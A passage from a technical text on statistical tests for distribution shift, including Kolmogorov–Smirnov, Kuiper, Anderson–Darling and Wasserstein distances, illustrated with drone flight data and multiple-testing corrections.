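The null distribution above assumes that no two readings are equal, but real sensors round their output, and some features take only a few values. Equal readings leave fewer places where a gap could appear, so chance produces smaller values of D than the formula allows for, and the p-values come out too large. Suppose a feature records only whether a flight took place at night, and half of all flights do. D is then the difference between the two samples' shares of night flights. With 100 flights in each sample, the usual threshold is 0.19, but a difference of about 0.14 would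 already be significant at the 5% level. The usual threshold therefore produces false alarms in under 1% of cases instead of 5%, and the test misses more real changes.

A *permutation test* accounts for tied readings. The analyst pools all the readings, shuffles them into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates D for the shuffled groups. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which D is at least as large as for the real groups. Every shuffle contains the same tied readings, so the comparison is fair. Jia's (2025) doctoral thesis gives a method that calculates the permutation p-value exactly, without random shuffling, for any mixture of continuous and repeated values. Jia also derives a large-sample formula that allows for ties and recommends it as an efficient alternative once the two samples together exceed 90,000 readings.

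No adjustment makes D meaningful if the values have no natural order. Suppose the training flights land on concrete, grass, gravel and metal in shares of 40, 10, 40 and 10%, and a scenario's flights in shares of 20, 30, 20 and 30%. In alphabetical order the cumulative gaps are 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0, so D is 0.2. If gravel is listed before grass, the gaps are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and D doubles to 0.4. The analyst should instead compare the shares directly, for example with a chi-square test.

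Time of day and wind direction do have an order, but it runs in a circle. If the training flights took place between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m., evenly split around midnight, and the scenario takes place at noon, D is 0.5 when the day starts at midnight and 1 when it starts at 6 a.m. *Kuiper's statistic* removes the ambiguity by adding the largest gap in one direction to the largest gap in the other:

V = max (F − G) + max (G − F).

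In this example V is 1 for both starting points. V is also 1 for the scenario at 7 °C, where D was only 0.5, so V is worth calculating for ordinary features whenever the training data may have a gap in the middle.

### Readings that depend on their neighbours

Dependence between readings, unlike ties, makes p-values too small. A flight that starts in a calm spell tends to stay calm for a while, so the D between two flights in the same climate can be far larger than expected under the null distribution.

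A common correction uses the *lag-1 autocorrelation* r, the correlation between each reading and the next. If the dependence fades steadily with time, n readings carry roughly as much information about the mean as

n_eff = n (1 − r)/(1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.9, 1,000 readings are worth about 53. Suppose a training flight and a scenario flight have 1,000 readings each and D is 0.15. The standard formula gives a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion. Using 53 for both sample sizes gives 0.59.

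Lanzante (2021), in *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, measured how serial correlation affects the KS test, using simulated daily data with autocorrelations from 0 to 0.9. His reference test used a null distribution of D simulated from series with matching autocorrelation. At the higher autocorrelations, in roughly 30 to 50% of comparisons, the ordinary KS test found a significant difference and the reference test did not. Using the effective sample size reduced the errors but reversed their direction, so that the test missed about 5 to 10% of the differences that the reference test found. He also compared neighbouring 20-year periods of daily temperatures from Central Park in New York, where the error rate was about 25% for the ordinary test and 15% with the effective sample size. The effective sample size comes from a formula for means,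 so it is only a rough correction for D. Lanzante recommends his simulated critical values instead, provided that the data follow the simple model of fading dependence used to simulate them.

Some users of the test underestimate this problem. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies the KS test to a measure of a language model's uncertainty at each step of a text. It checks 18,705 generated sequences for dependence and finds a median autocorrelation of only 0.06. But it then wrongly argues that the false-alarm rate stays correct even when readings are dependent, because the test is distribution-free. The test works for any shape of distribution, but only if the readings are independent, and Lanzante's results show what happens when they aren't. The error probably matters little for the typical sequence, and more for the 16% with an autocorrelation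 above 0.3 or below −0.3.

*Thinning*, or keeping only every k-th reading, is the simplest remedy. If the correlation between readings one second apart is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor each second, it is 0.12 after 20 seconds and 0.04 after 30. Thinning can work less well when dependence lasts longer. *Instability and Information* (2015) compared pairs of series from the same simulated model, for which independent readings would give an average p-value of 0.5. The p-values were too low and rose only slowly as more readings were dropped. With a fixed amount of thinning, they fell again as the series grew longer.

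Another remedy is the *block bootstrap*, which builds artificial series by drawing whole runs of consecutive readings, preserving most of the dependence between them. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, developed a version that compares one series with a family of distributions, such as the normal. They ran it 10,000 times in each of many settings where the null hypothesis was true, so a 5% test should have rejected it 5% of the time. With 400 readings, the test rejected it 5.9% of the time at an autocorrelation of about 0.7 and 14% of the time at 0.92. Doubling the readings to 800 at 0.92 only lowered the rate to 12%. They recommend at least 400 readings for moderate dependence and leave the two-sample version to future work.

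The ordinary permutation test does not help here, because shuffling individual readings destroys the dependence that caused the problem. The drone's developer can shuffle whole flights instead, if the flights are independent of one another. A few long flights still provide little evidence, however many readings they contain. Three training flights and three scenario flights can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and swapping the groups leaves D unchanged, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. Galletti and colleagues took a similar approach to dependence. They ran five separate simulations for each condition, pooled them to calculate D, and used the spread of D between runs as a measure of uncertainty.

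### Weakness in the tails

Moving a share q of a sample's readings changes D by at most q, however far they move. If 1% of a scenario's readings are violent gusts and the rest follow the training distribution, the underlying D is at most 0.01. With 1,000 readings in each sample, the threshold is 0.061, so the gusts alone cannot push D past it. Each sample would need about 37,000 readings for a D of 0.01 to reach the threshold.

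Even the smaller samples contain substantial evidence of a shift. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that the ten highest of the 2,000 pooled readings all come from the scenario is about 1 in 1,000. The KS test misses such a pattern because it uses the same threshold at every wind speed, while the random variation of the gap changes with wind speed. At a point where the true distribution function equals F, the standard deviation of the gap is √(F(1 − F)(n+m)/(nm)). This is five times larger at the median than at the point that 99% of readings fall below. The larger variation near the median therefore sets the threshold that a gap in the tail must also exceed.

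Two other statistics add up the gaps over all the pooled readings instead of taking only the largest. With N = n + m, the *Cramér–von Mises* statistic is

T = (nm/N²) Σ (F − G)²,

and the *Anderson–Darling* statistic is

A² = (nm/N²) Σ (F − G)² / (H(1 − H)),

where H is the distribution function of the pooled readings, and the second sum leaves out the highest value, where H is 1. Dividing by H(1 − H) gives more weight to gaps in the tails, where chance gaps are small.

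| Statistic | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Kuiper, V | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Cramér–von Mises, T | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Anderson–Darling, A² | 0.60 | 0.11 | 1.64 |

B has a gap at only one of its ten pooled readings, so it is closest to the training data by both sums. The Anderson–Darling weighting raises B's score relative to A's only modestly, from 11% to 18%, even though B has the most dangerous gust.

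Anderson–Darling is still the better general-purpose test. Engmann and Cousineau (2011), whose main interest was comparing response times, found it more powerful than the KS test when two distributions differed in location, spread or symmetry, and also when they had the same mean and standard deviation and differed only in the tails. They also found that the KS test produced false alarms less often than its nominal level. The five-reading table shows one cause of this. A test at the 5% level there has an actual false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

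But the Anderson–Darling test would usually miss the 1% of gusts too. With 1,000 readings in each sample, those gusts raise A² by only about 0.2 on average, whereas A² averages 1 under the null hypothesis and must exceed about 2.5 to reject it at the 5% level. An engineer who worries about rare extremes should count the readings beyond a stated limit in each sample and compare the counts.

All four statistics depend only on the order of the readings, so none of them would change if B's gust were 60 m/s instead of 16. Jia proposes a statistic that responds to horizontal distance. For a single feature, it is the side length of the largest square that fits between the two step functions. Its value depends on the feature's units, so Jia tunes the test by choosing the scale that gives it the most power in the tails.

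## The Wasserstein distance

The *Wasserstein distance* (W1) is the smallest average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into another. The KS distance depends only on the order of the readings, while W1 also depends on how far apart they are.

### Moving one sample onto another

In 1781 the mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least work, measured as mass times distance. He required all the sand at one spot to go to a single destination. Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) show in *Statistical Optimal Transport* that this can make the task impossible, because mass concentrated at one point cannot fill two separate places. In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich allowed the mass at a point to be split, and W1 is the least work under that rule.

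Suppose there are n training readings xᵢ, each carrying a share 1/n of the mass, and m scenario readings yⱼ, each of which must receive a share 1/m. If Tᵢⱼ is the mass that goes from xᵢ to yⱼ, then

W1 = min Σ Tᵢⱼ |xᵢ − yⱼ|.

The minimum is over all tables of non-negative Tᵢⱼ whose rows each add up to 1/n and whose columns each add up to 1/m.

For scenario C, one plan moves every training reading up by 2 m/s, so the average distance moved is 2 m/s. Another leaves 4, 5 and 6 in place and moves 2 to 7 and 3 to 8, which also averages (5 + 5)/5 = 2 m/s. No plan has a smaller average, because C's mean is 2 m/s above the training mean, and moving the mass by less than 2 m/s on average cannot raise the mean by 2 m/s.

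With a single feature there is no need to search for the best plan. If two movements cross, so that the lower of two training readings goes to the higher of two scenario readings, swapping the destinations never raises the total distance. Matching the readings in sorted order is therefore always optimal. For samples of equal size,

W1 = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|,

where x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest training reading and y₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest scenario reading. The sorted gaps are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 for scenario A, 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 for B and 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 for C, so W1 is 1, 2 and 2 m/s. These gaps are also the vertical distances from the diagonal in a quantile-quantile plot.

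For samples of unequal size, the sum becomes an integral over *quantile functions*, which give the value that a fraction u of the data does not exceed:

W1 = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du.

Suppose a short scenario has two readings, 5 and 9 m/s. The training readings 2 and 3 go to 5, the readings 5 and 6 go to 9, and the reading 4 splits equally between 5 and 9. The total is 0.2 × (3 + 2 + 4 + 3) + 0.1 × (1 + 5) = 3 m/s.

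There is a third way to calculate the same number. In any plan, at least a share |F(x) − G(x)| of the mass has to cross the point x, because the two samples have different shares of their readings below it. Adding this up over all x gives

W1 = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx,

the area between the two distribution functions. For scenario B the gap is 0.2 from 6 to 16 m/s and zero elsewhere, and 0.2 × 10 = 2.

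### W1 and KS on one feature

The KS distance is the greatest height of the region between the two distribution functions, and W1 is its area.

| Scenario | KS distance | W1 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A (all readings 1 m/s higher) | 0.2 | 1 |
| B (one reading moved from 6 to 16 m/s) | 0.2 | 2 |
| C (all readings 2 m/s higher) | 0.4 | 2 |

KS gives A and B the same distance because it ignores how far B's gust lies from the other readings. W1 gives B and C the same distance because moving one reading by 10 m/s adds as much as moving five readings by 2 m/s each. An engineer who calculates both distances can tell all three scenarios apart.

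In this table, W1 equals the difference between the means, as it always does when one distribution function never rises above the other. W1 adds information beyond the means when mass has to move in both directions. For example, the 100 training flights at around 2 °C and 12 °C have a mean of about 7 °C, the same as a scenario flown entirely at 7 °C, but W1 between the two temperature distributions is about 5 °C.

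Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means μ apart show how the distances behave as a shift grows. Every quantile moves by μ, so W1 = μ. The gap between the distribution functions is largest midway between the means, so D = Φ(μ/2) − Φ(−μ/2) = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Difference in means, μ | KS distance | W1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
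| 1 | 0.383 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 6 |

For small shifts, the KS statistic D is nearly proportional to W1, with D about 0.4 times μ. By μ = 5, the distributions hardly overlap and D has almost reached its maximum. Increasing μ from 5 to 6 raises D by 1% and W1 by 20%.

Geologists also choose between KS and Wasserstein distances when they compare the ages of mineral grains in different sediments. Lipp and Vermeesch (2023), in *The Wasserstein distance as a dissimilarity metric for comparing detrital age spectra*, slid a single-peaked age distribution past a fixed one with two peaks. KS rose in steps as the peaks aligned and separated. Beyond an offset of about 400 million years, the distributions no longer overlapped and KS stayed at 1, but the Wasserstein distance kept growing. They used W2, the square root of the least average squared distance, but W1 would also have kept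 growing.

They also describe a case that favours KS. Three sediment sources have ages of about 10, 20 and 100 million years, and each of two samples is an equal mixture of two neighbouring sources. A geologist interested only in the proportions would expect each mixture to lie halfway between its sources. KS placed them roughly there, but W2 did not, partly because it squares distances. If the peaks are narrow, W2 puts the mixture of the 20- and 100-million-year sources 57 million years from each, although the sources are only 80 million years apart. W1 puts it 40 million years from each, exactly halfway. However, W1 still depends on the age gap between the sources, so it puts the other mixture only 5 million years from each of its sources, while KS gives 0.5 in both cases. KS therefore suits questions about the shares of a few known conditions, such as how many flights carry each of three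 standard loads. W1 is better when larger differences in the feature's value should count for more.

The KS distance D also limits W1 when all the readings lie in a range of width w. The area between the two cumulative distribution functions is then at most w times the largest vertical gap between them, so W1 ≤ w × D. A small KS distance therefore rules out a large W1 for a feature with narrow physical limits, but not for one that can take extreme values.

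### Units and scaling

W1 has the same units as the feature, so a value such as 2 m/s is easier to interpret than a KS statistic. However, an engineer must scale a W1 of 2 m/s and a W1 of 0.5 kg before comparing them. Dividing W1 by a constant does not change the order of scenarios on one feature, but it can change the order when the scenarios differ in different features.

Suppose the five training flights carried payloads of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.4 kg, and the operating domain allows winds up to 20 m/s and payloads up to 4 kg. Scenario C has stronger wind than the training flights but the same payloads. Another scenario has the training winds, but every payload is 0.5 kg heavier.

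| Divide W1 by | Scenario C (2 m/s) | Heavier loads (0.5 kg) | Further from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation (1.58 m/s, 1.01 kg) | 1.26 | 0.49 | C |
| Interquartile range (2 m/s, 0.2 kg) | 1.0 | 2.5 | Heavier loads |
| Domain width (20 m/s, 4 kg) | 0.10 | 0.125 | Heavier loads |

The single 3.4 kg flight accounts for most of the standard deviation of payload but does not affect the interquartile range. Neither is the correct scale in general. The interquartile range is also zero if more than three-quarters of the flights carry the same load, so W1 cannot be divided by it in that case. The domain width does not depend on the training sample, so adding training data does not change it, but it also does not reflect how much the training data varied.

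Whichever scale the engineer chooses, it should be the same for every scenario. Dividing each scenario's W1 by its own standard deviation gives 0.63 for A, 0.35 for B and 1.26 for C. B then appears closest to the training data despite having the most violent gust, because the gust raises B's standard deviation to 5.7 m/s.

Taking logarithms leaves KS unchanged but makes W1 depend on ratios, so that going from 1 to 2 kg counts as much as going from 2 to 4 kg. Lipp and Vermeesch took logarithms of mica ages from a line of sites across the Himalaya, where many samples barely overlap. A map of the samples drawn from the resulting W2 distances followed the known change in age from south to north better than a map drawn from KS distances. They judged the maps by eye, so the comparison is evidence that the Wasserstein distance can be useful but doesn't measure how much better it is than KS.

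Features with no natural order need a different cost. *Computational Optimal Transport (2018)* notes that if any change of value costs 1 and no change costs 0, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation distance, which is one minus the overlap. For the four landing surfaces, this distance is 0.4 in any order, whereas D was 0.2 or 0.4 depending on how they were listed. For wind direction and time of day, the cost can be the shorter distance around the circle, and fast methods exist for this case too.

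### Single extreme readings

Moving a share q of the readings by a distance L changes W1 by at most qL, and L has no upper limit. If B's gust were 60 m/s instead of 16, W1 would rise from 2 to 10.8 m/s.

This sensitivity is useful when the extremes are real and the consequences worsen with distance from the training data. A controller trained in winds of up to 6 m/s may well cope with 7 m/s but is less likely to cope with 16 m/s. The sensitivity is harmful when the extremes are errors. Suppose a scenario with 1,000 readings matches the training data, except that a sensor has recorded a missing value as 999. That one entry adds about 1 m/s to W1, as much as raising every reading by 1 m/s would. Analysts should check for such codes and for impossible values before calculating W1. Capping readings at the limits of the operating domain also helps, but it hides how far genuine readings lie outside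 the domain.

W1 is an average, so it does not reliably reveal rare extremes. If 1% of a large scenario's readings are 16 m/s gusts and the rest follow the training distribution, whose mean is 4 m/s, the underlying W1 is about 0.12 m/s. A harmless increase of 0.12 m/s in every reading gives the same W1. The largest gaps between the sorted samples, or a quantile-quantile plot, will distinguish the two cases.

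W2 gives more weight to long movements. It is 1 m/s for scenario A, 4.5 for B and 2 for C, so it separates the two scenarios that W1 ties. Lipp and Vermeesch use a formula that splits its square into three parts:

W2² = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2 s t (1 − ρ).

Here s and t are the two standard deviations, calculated with a divisor of n, and ρ is the correlation between the sorted samples. For C, W2² is 4, all of it from the difference in means. For B, W2² is 20, of which the difference in means contributes 4.0, the difference in standard deviations 13.6 and the remaining difference in shape 2.4. However, W2 is even more sensitive to faulty readings.

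### Several features at once

The definition also works for several features if |xᵢ − yⱼ| is replaced by a distance between two points, such as the straight-line distance after scaling. Suppose two training flights have scaled wind and payload values of (0, 0) and (3, 4), and two scenario flights have (3, 0) and (3, 8). Pairing them in that order gives an average distance of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. The other pairing gives (8.5 + 4)/2 = 6.3, so W1 is the smaller average, 3.5.

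Points in a plane have no sorted order, so the shortcut for one feature does not work. With equal sample sizes there is always an optimal plan that pairs the points one to one, but two samples of 20 flights allow more than 10¹⁸ pairings. Software instead treats the minimisation over Tᵢⱼ as a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. *A Survey on Algorithmic Developments in Optimal Transport Problem with Applications (2025)* describes the usual exact method, the network simplex algorithm, which starts from a valid plan and repeatedly reroutes mass around a loop of points to lower the objective.

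*A Network Simplex Framework For Discrete Unbalanced Optimal Transport (2026)* gives a worst-case running time for advanced versions of the algorithm that grows as n³, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of readings in each sample. At that rate, ten times as many readings take about a thousand times as long. Memory can run out first, since two samples of 10,000 readings have 100 million pairwise distances, which take up 0.8 gigabytes at the standard 8 bytes each. By contrast, sorting 10,000 readings of a single feature takes a fraction of a second.

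A common approximation adds a reward for plans that spread the mass over many pairs. The *Sinkhorn algorithm* solves this modified problem by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table, which runs efficiently on modern hardware. The result depends on the strength of the reward, so the two should be reported together. Another approximation, the sliced Wasserstein distance, averages one-dimensional distances over many directions.

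De Gelder and colleagues used the exact form to judge whether artificial driving scenarios resembled recorded ones. They described each case of a leading car braking with 53 numbers: its acceleration at 50 moments, the duration, the initial speed and the initial time gap between the cars. They divided each number by its standard deviation. Acceleration would still have dominated the distance, so they gave each of its 50 values a weight of 1/√50, which made the 50 together count as much as one other number.

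Their first measure was the Wasserstein distance between 10,000 generated scenarios and 230 recorded ones that they had kept out of the fitting. Copies of the 920 recorded scenarios used for fitting scored about as well on this measure as their best generator. They therefore added a penalty equal to a quarter of the amount by which the distance to the held-out scenarios exceeded the distance to the fitting data. With the penalty, the generator scored 0.84 and the copies scored 0.97, where lower is better. In this application, a small Wasserstein distance was not enough to show that the generated scenarios were as varied as real traffic.

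### Sample size and dimension

The W1 distance between a sample and the distribution it was drawn from shrinks as the sample size n grows, but slowly when there are many features. It shrinks as n^(−1/2) with one feature, as n^(−1/2)√(log n) with two, and as n^(−1/d) with d ≥ 3. Fournier and Guillin (2013) proved bounds of this kind for unbounded data in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, provided that extreme values are rare enough. For a single feature, slightly more than a finite variance is sufficient.

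Convergence rates alone do not show how large the error is. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives explicit upper bounds on the average error. The figures below apply when every feature has a range of width 1 and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any one feature.

| Features | Bound, 1,000 readings | Bound, 100,000 readings | Extra data needed to halve it |
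|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.077 | 0.0077 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.080 | 8 times |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 32 times |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 512 times |

The actual errors are smaller than the bound. For one feature spread evenly over its range, the average error is about 0.31/√n, roughly an eighth of the bound. But the error is still large with many features. To turn an evenly spread distribution into a sample, each part of the mass has to move at least as far as the nearest reading. In nine dimensions, even the nearest of 100,000 readings is usually far away, so the error is at least 0.12. Scenario C's shift of 2 m/s is 0.10 on this scale if the domain allows winds up to 20 m/s, so most of the measured distance would be sampling error.

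The relevant dimension is that of the data, which can be lower than the number of features. If payload, battery drain and motor temperature almost determine one another, the flights lie close to a curve or surface in the feature space. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, studied convergence rates of this kind, in which d is the dimension of the distribution itself. With highly redundant sensor data, the empirical distance may therefore converge faster than the table suggests, but an engineer would have to estimate the dimension to rely on this.

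### Permutation tests and out-of-distribution detection

Unlike the KS distance, W1 does not have a single null distribution for all continuous features. Its typical size under the null hypothesis depends on the feature's spread and shape, and changes with the units, for example from metres per second to kilometres per hour. Ramdas, García Trillos and Cuturi (2015), in *On Wasserstein Two Sample Testing and Related Families of Nonparametric Tests*, show that this dependence remains in large samples. The usual solution is again a permutation test, with W1 in place of D.

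For five readings in each sample, all 252 divisions can be counted.

| Scenario | W1 (m/s) | p-value from W1 | p-value from KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.14 | 0.87 |

B and C have the same W1 but very different p-values. However B's readings are divided, one group has the gust and the other has no reading above 6 m/s, so every division gives a W1 of at least 2. The gust raises B's W1, but one gust among ten readings is no evidence that the two distributions differ. For C, only 36 divisions give a W1 of 2 or more. C's KS p-value is higher because 220 divisions produce a gap of 0.4 somewhere, but few of them have gaps that large over most of the range.

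Like the permutation test for KS, the test requires independence, so the drone's developer should again shuffle whole flights. With several features, each shuffle also requires solving a new transport problem, although the pairwise distances only need to be calculated once.

Ramdas and colleagues also construct a Wasserstein test that needs no shuffling. It computes the fraction of scenario readings at or below each training quantile and compares these fractions with the even spread expected under the null hypothesis. The result depends only on the rank order of the readings, so the test lacks the sensitivity to distance that distinguishes W1 from KS.

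*Out-of-distribution detection* means recognising data that do not come from the training distribution. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) analyses a test based on √m × W, where m is the number of new readings and W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. If √m × W grows without limit as m increases, the test eventually detects the shift every time. If it shrinks to zero, the test detects the shift no more often than it raises false alarms. If it levels off at a positive value, the detection rate settles between the false-alarm rate and 1. A batch of 10,000 readings can therefore reveal shifts about ten times smaller than a batch of 100 can.

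They recommend the Wasserstein distance over KS partly because it is easier to calculate for several features. But Ramdas and colleagues conclude from the n^(−1/d) rate that the unmodified distance may be a poor choice for such data. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the condition on √m × W refers to the underlying distributions, while a test on raw samples with many features has to detect the shift among much larger sampling errors.

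The experiments by Caron and colleagues do not settle the matter. In one, they reduced simulated data with 100 features to two and treated those as normally distributed, so they could calculate the distance with a formula and avoid the slow convergence. All the distances they tried detected the shift well once it approached one standard deviation. In the other, a classifier trained on handwritten digits received a mixture of digits and pictures of clothing. The Wasserstein detector ranked a random clothing picture as more unusual than a random digit 85.3% of the time, only slightly more often than a detector based on entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty (84.8%). The Wasserstein detector measured how far the classifier's output for each picture was from complete indecision, and did not compare the new pictures with the training data.

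## Testing one feature at a time on multivariate data

The exact Wasserstein distance for several features is slow to compute and needs a lot of data, so most engineers compare a scenario with the training data one feature at a time. They then look for the features that changed, or combine the results into a single verdict.

### The case for separate comparisons

Testing each feature separately is fast, because each test only sorts the values of one feature. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, timed several methods on data from the online retailer Trendyol. KS tests of 11 features took a median of 0.07 seconds per comparison. An exact joint test, which computes the similarity of every pair of rows, took 36 seconds, even though it used only 3,000 rows from each sample while the KS tests used at least 10,000.

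Separate comparisons also need less data, because the accuracy of each one does not depend on how many other features there are.

Finally, the results are easy to act on. If W1 is 2 m/s for wind and zero for payload, the drone's developer knows to collect more training flights in strong wind. A single joint distance would not show which feature had changed.

Different joint distributions can have the same marginals, so the joint distribution can change without changing any marginal. Testing one feature at a time relies on the usually unstated assumption that this does not happen. A change in any marginal, however, always changes the joint distribution.

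### Opposite correlations

Suppose the developer measures wind and payload in standard deviations from their training means, and each follows a standard normal distribution. In training, their correlation is +0.9 because the test team flew its heaviest loads on the windiest days. In a new scenario, the operator lightens the load when the wind picks up, and the correlation is −0.9, but each feature still follows a standard normal distribution.

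| Condition | Training | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Wind more than 1 SD above average | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Payload more than 1 SD below average | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Wind above average and payload below | 7.2% | 42.8% |
| Wind more than 1 SD above and payload more than 1 SD below | 1 in 7 million | 11.5% |

For two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, the probability that the first is above its mean and the second is below its mean is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), which gives the third row.

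Strong wind with a light payload almost never occurred in training but now occurs on about one flight in nine. Comparing one feature at a time cannot detect this change. The density curves coincide, and the underlying KS distance, W1 and every other distance between the marginals are zero. Even with a million independent flights in each sample, a 5% KS test on wind would reject the null hypothesis only 5% of the time.

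Suppose that in the five training flights, the winds of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 m/s went with payloads of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.4 kg, in that order. A scenario with the same winds but the payloads in reverse order has the same readings of each feature, so D and W1 are zero for both features, even though the drone now carries 1.0 kg instead of 3.4 kg in the 6 m/s wind.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations of 100 normally distributed features to show that testing each feature separately can miss changes in correlation. Each run applied a KS test to every feature, corrected for the number of tests, with 87,900 new readings. When every mean moved by 0.01 standard deviations, the tests detected the shift in all 100 runs. When the features instead became correlated, with pairwise correlations between 0.05 and 0.08, the tests missed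 the shift in 91 to 99% of runs. (The paper gives the correlated data a mean of 1, which must be a misprint for 0, because these tests could not miss a shift of one standard deviation.) The tests also raised an alarm in 5% of runs without any shift, so they had essentially no ability to detect the correlations.

Even correlations this small can greatly increase the spread of a sum of many features. The sum of the 100 features has a standard deviation of 10 if they are independent, but about 30 if every pair has a correlation of 0.08. A model that adds up many weak signals could therefore produce far more extreme totals than it did in training, even though each signal looked normal on its own.

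Pullu and colleagues found the same weakness in artificial data streams where the distribution of the inputs stayed the same and only their relation to the label changed. They tested the label as a column too. In two of the five families of streams, KS tests on single columns missed every change, while tests on combinations of columns detected all of them.

### Fifty tests at once

Testing many features also creates false alarms. If a scenario has 50 independent features and none has shifted, each 5% test has a 95% chance of staying silent. The probability of at least one alarm is

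1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

If an engineer tests 50 features at the 5% significance level and none has shifted, an average of 2.5 will still appear to have shifted. An engineer who reports only the most striking feature will therefore nearly always report a shift that did not happen.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level α by the number of tests, so with K features, a feature counts as shifted only if its p-value is below α/K. The probability of at least one false alarm is then at most the sum of the separate probabilities, K × α/K = α, however the features depend on one another. With α = 0.05 and 50 features, each test uses a level of 0.001.

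The stricter level makes real shifts harder to detect. The table shows how the KS threshold rises with 1,000 readings in each sample.

| Features tested | Level for each test | KS threshold | Equivalent shift in the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.061 | 0.15 standard deviations |
| 50 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.22 standard deviations |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.103 | 0.26 standard deviations |

The developer would need about 2,060 readings in each sample to bring the threshold for 50 features back to 0.061. Going from 50 features to 1,000 raises the threshold much less than going from 1 to 50, because the threshold grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features.

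With very small samples, the Bonferroni correction can make it impossible to detect a shift. If each sample has five readings, the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or 0.0079. With seven features, Bonferroni requires a p-value below 0.0071, so the test cannot flag any feature, even one whose two samples don't overlap at all.

*False-discovery-rate control* instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features, counting the share as zero if there are no flags. In the usual method, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, the analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position i at which the p-value is at most iα/K, and flags the features in positions 1 to i. This guarantees an expected share of at most α for independent tests and for many kinds of positive dependence.

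Suppose the six smallest p-values among 50 features are as follows and the other 44 are all above 0.05.

| Position | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Without a correction, the analyst would flag six features. Benjamini–Hochberg flags four and Bonferroni flags two. If no feature has shifted, every flag is false, so Benjamini–Hochberg, like Bonferroni, keeps the chance of any flag at or below 5%. Its extra power comes from allowing some false flags when some features have shifted.

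*Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation for DataEval, a library that checks machine-learning data, recommends the Bonferroni correction when a shift in any feature would call for action and false-discovery-rate control when the aim is to identify which features shifted. It also warns that neither correction detects a change confined to the relationships between features, such as when sensor noise that was independent across channels becomes correlated. A correction only changes how small a p-value has to be. In the example with opposite correlations, the p-values for wind and payload contain no information about the shift, so no threshold can reveal it.

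### What a count of shifted features depends on

A count such as "3 of 10 features shifted" depends on how the engineers recorded the conditions as well as on how much the conditions changed. Suppose the drone logs wind speed in metres per second, kilometres per hour and knots. The KS distance is the same for all three, so one change in the wind counts as three shifted features. If the drone instead logged payload in three units and wind speed in one, the same change would count as one shifted feature.

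Duplicated features also make false alarms cluster. With 50 independent features and no shift, uncorrected 5% tests raise 2.5 false alarms on average and rarely more than 6. If the 50 features are really ten features recorded five times each, the average is still 2.5, but the alarms come in groups of five. The chance of at least one alarm falls from 92% to 40%. When a false alarm does occur, it is repeated five times and looks like strong evidence of a shift.

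Duplicate features also affect corrections for multiple testing. Bonferroni becomes too strict. If ten features are each recorded five times, it holds the chance of a false alarm to about 1% instead of the intended 5%, so it misses more real shifts. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, duplicates of a shifted feature make it easier for other features to be flagged as shifted. If wind has clearly shifted, the next feature needs a p-value of at most 2α/K when wind appears once, but the limit rises to 4α/K when wind appears three times. Features that are strongly correlated but not identical cause milder versions of the same problems.

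Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, replace the Bonferroni level with a threshold estimated from the data. They randomly split the original data in half 100 times, run all the tests on each pair of halves, and record the smallest p-value. Since there is no shift between the halves, using the 5th percentile of these p-values as the threshold gives a false-alarm rate of about 5%, however the features are related. The drone's developer would again have to split by whole flights.

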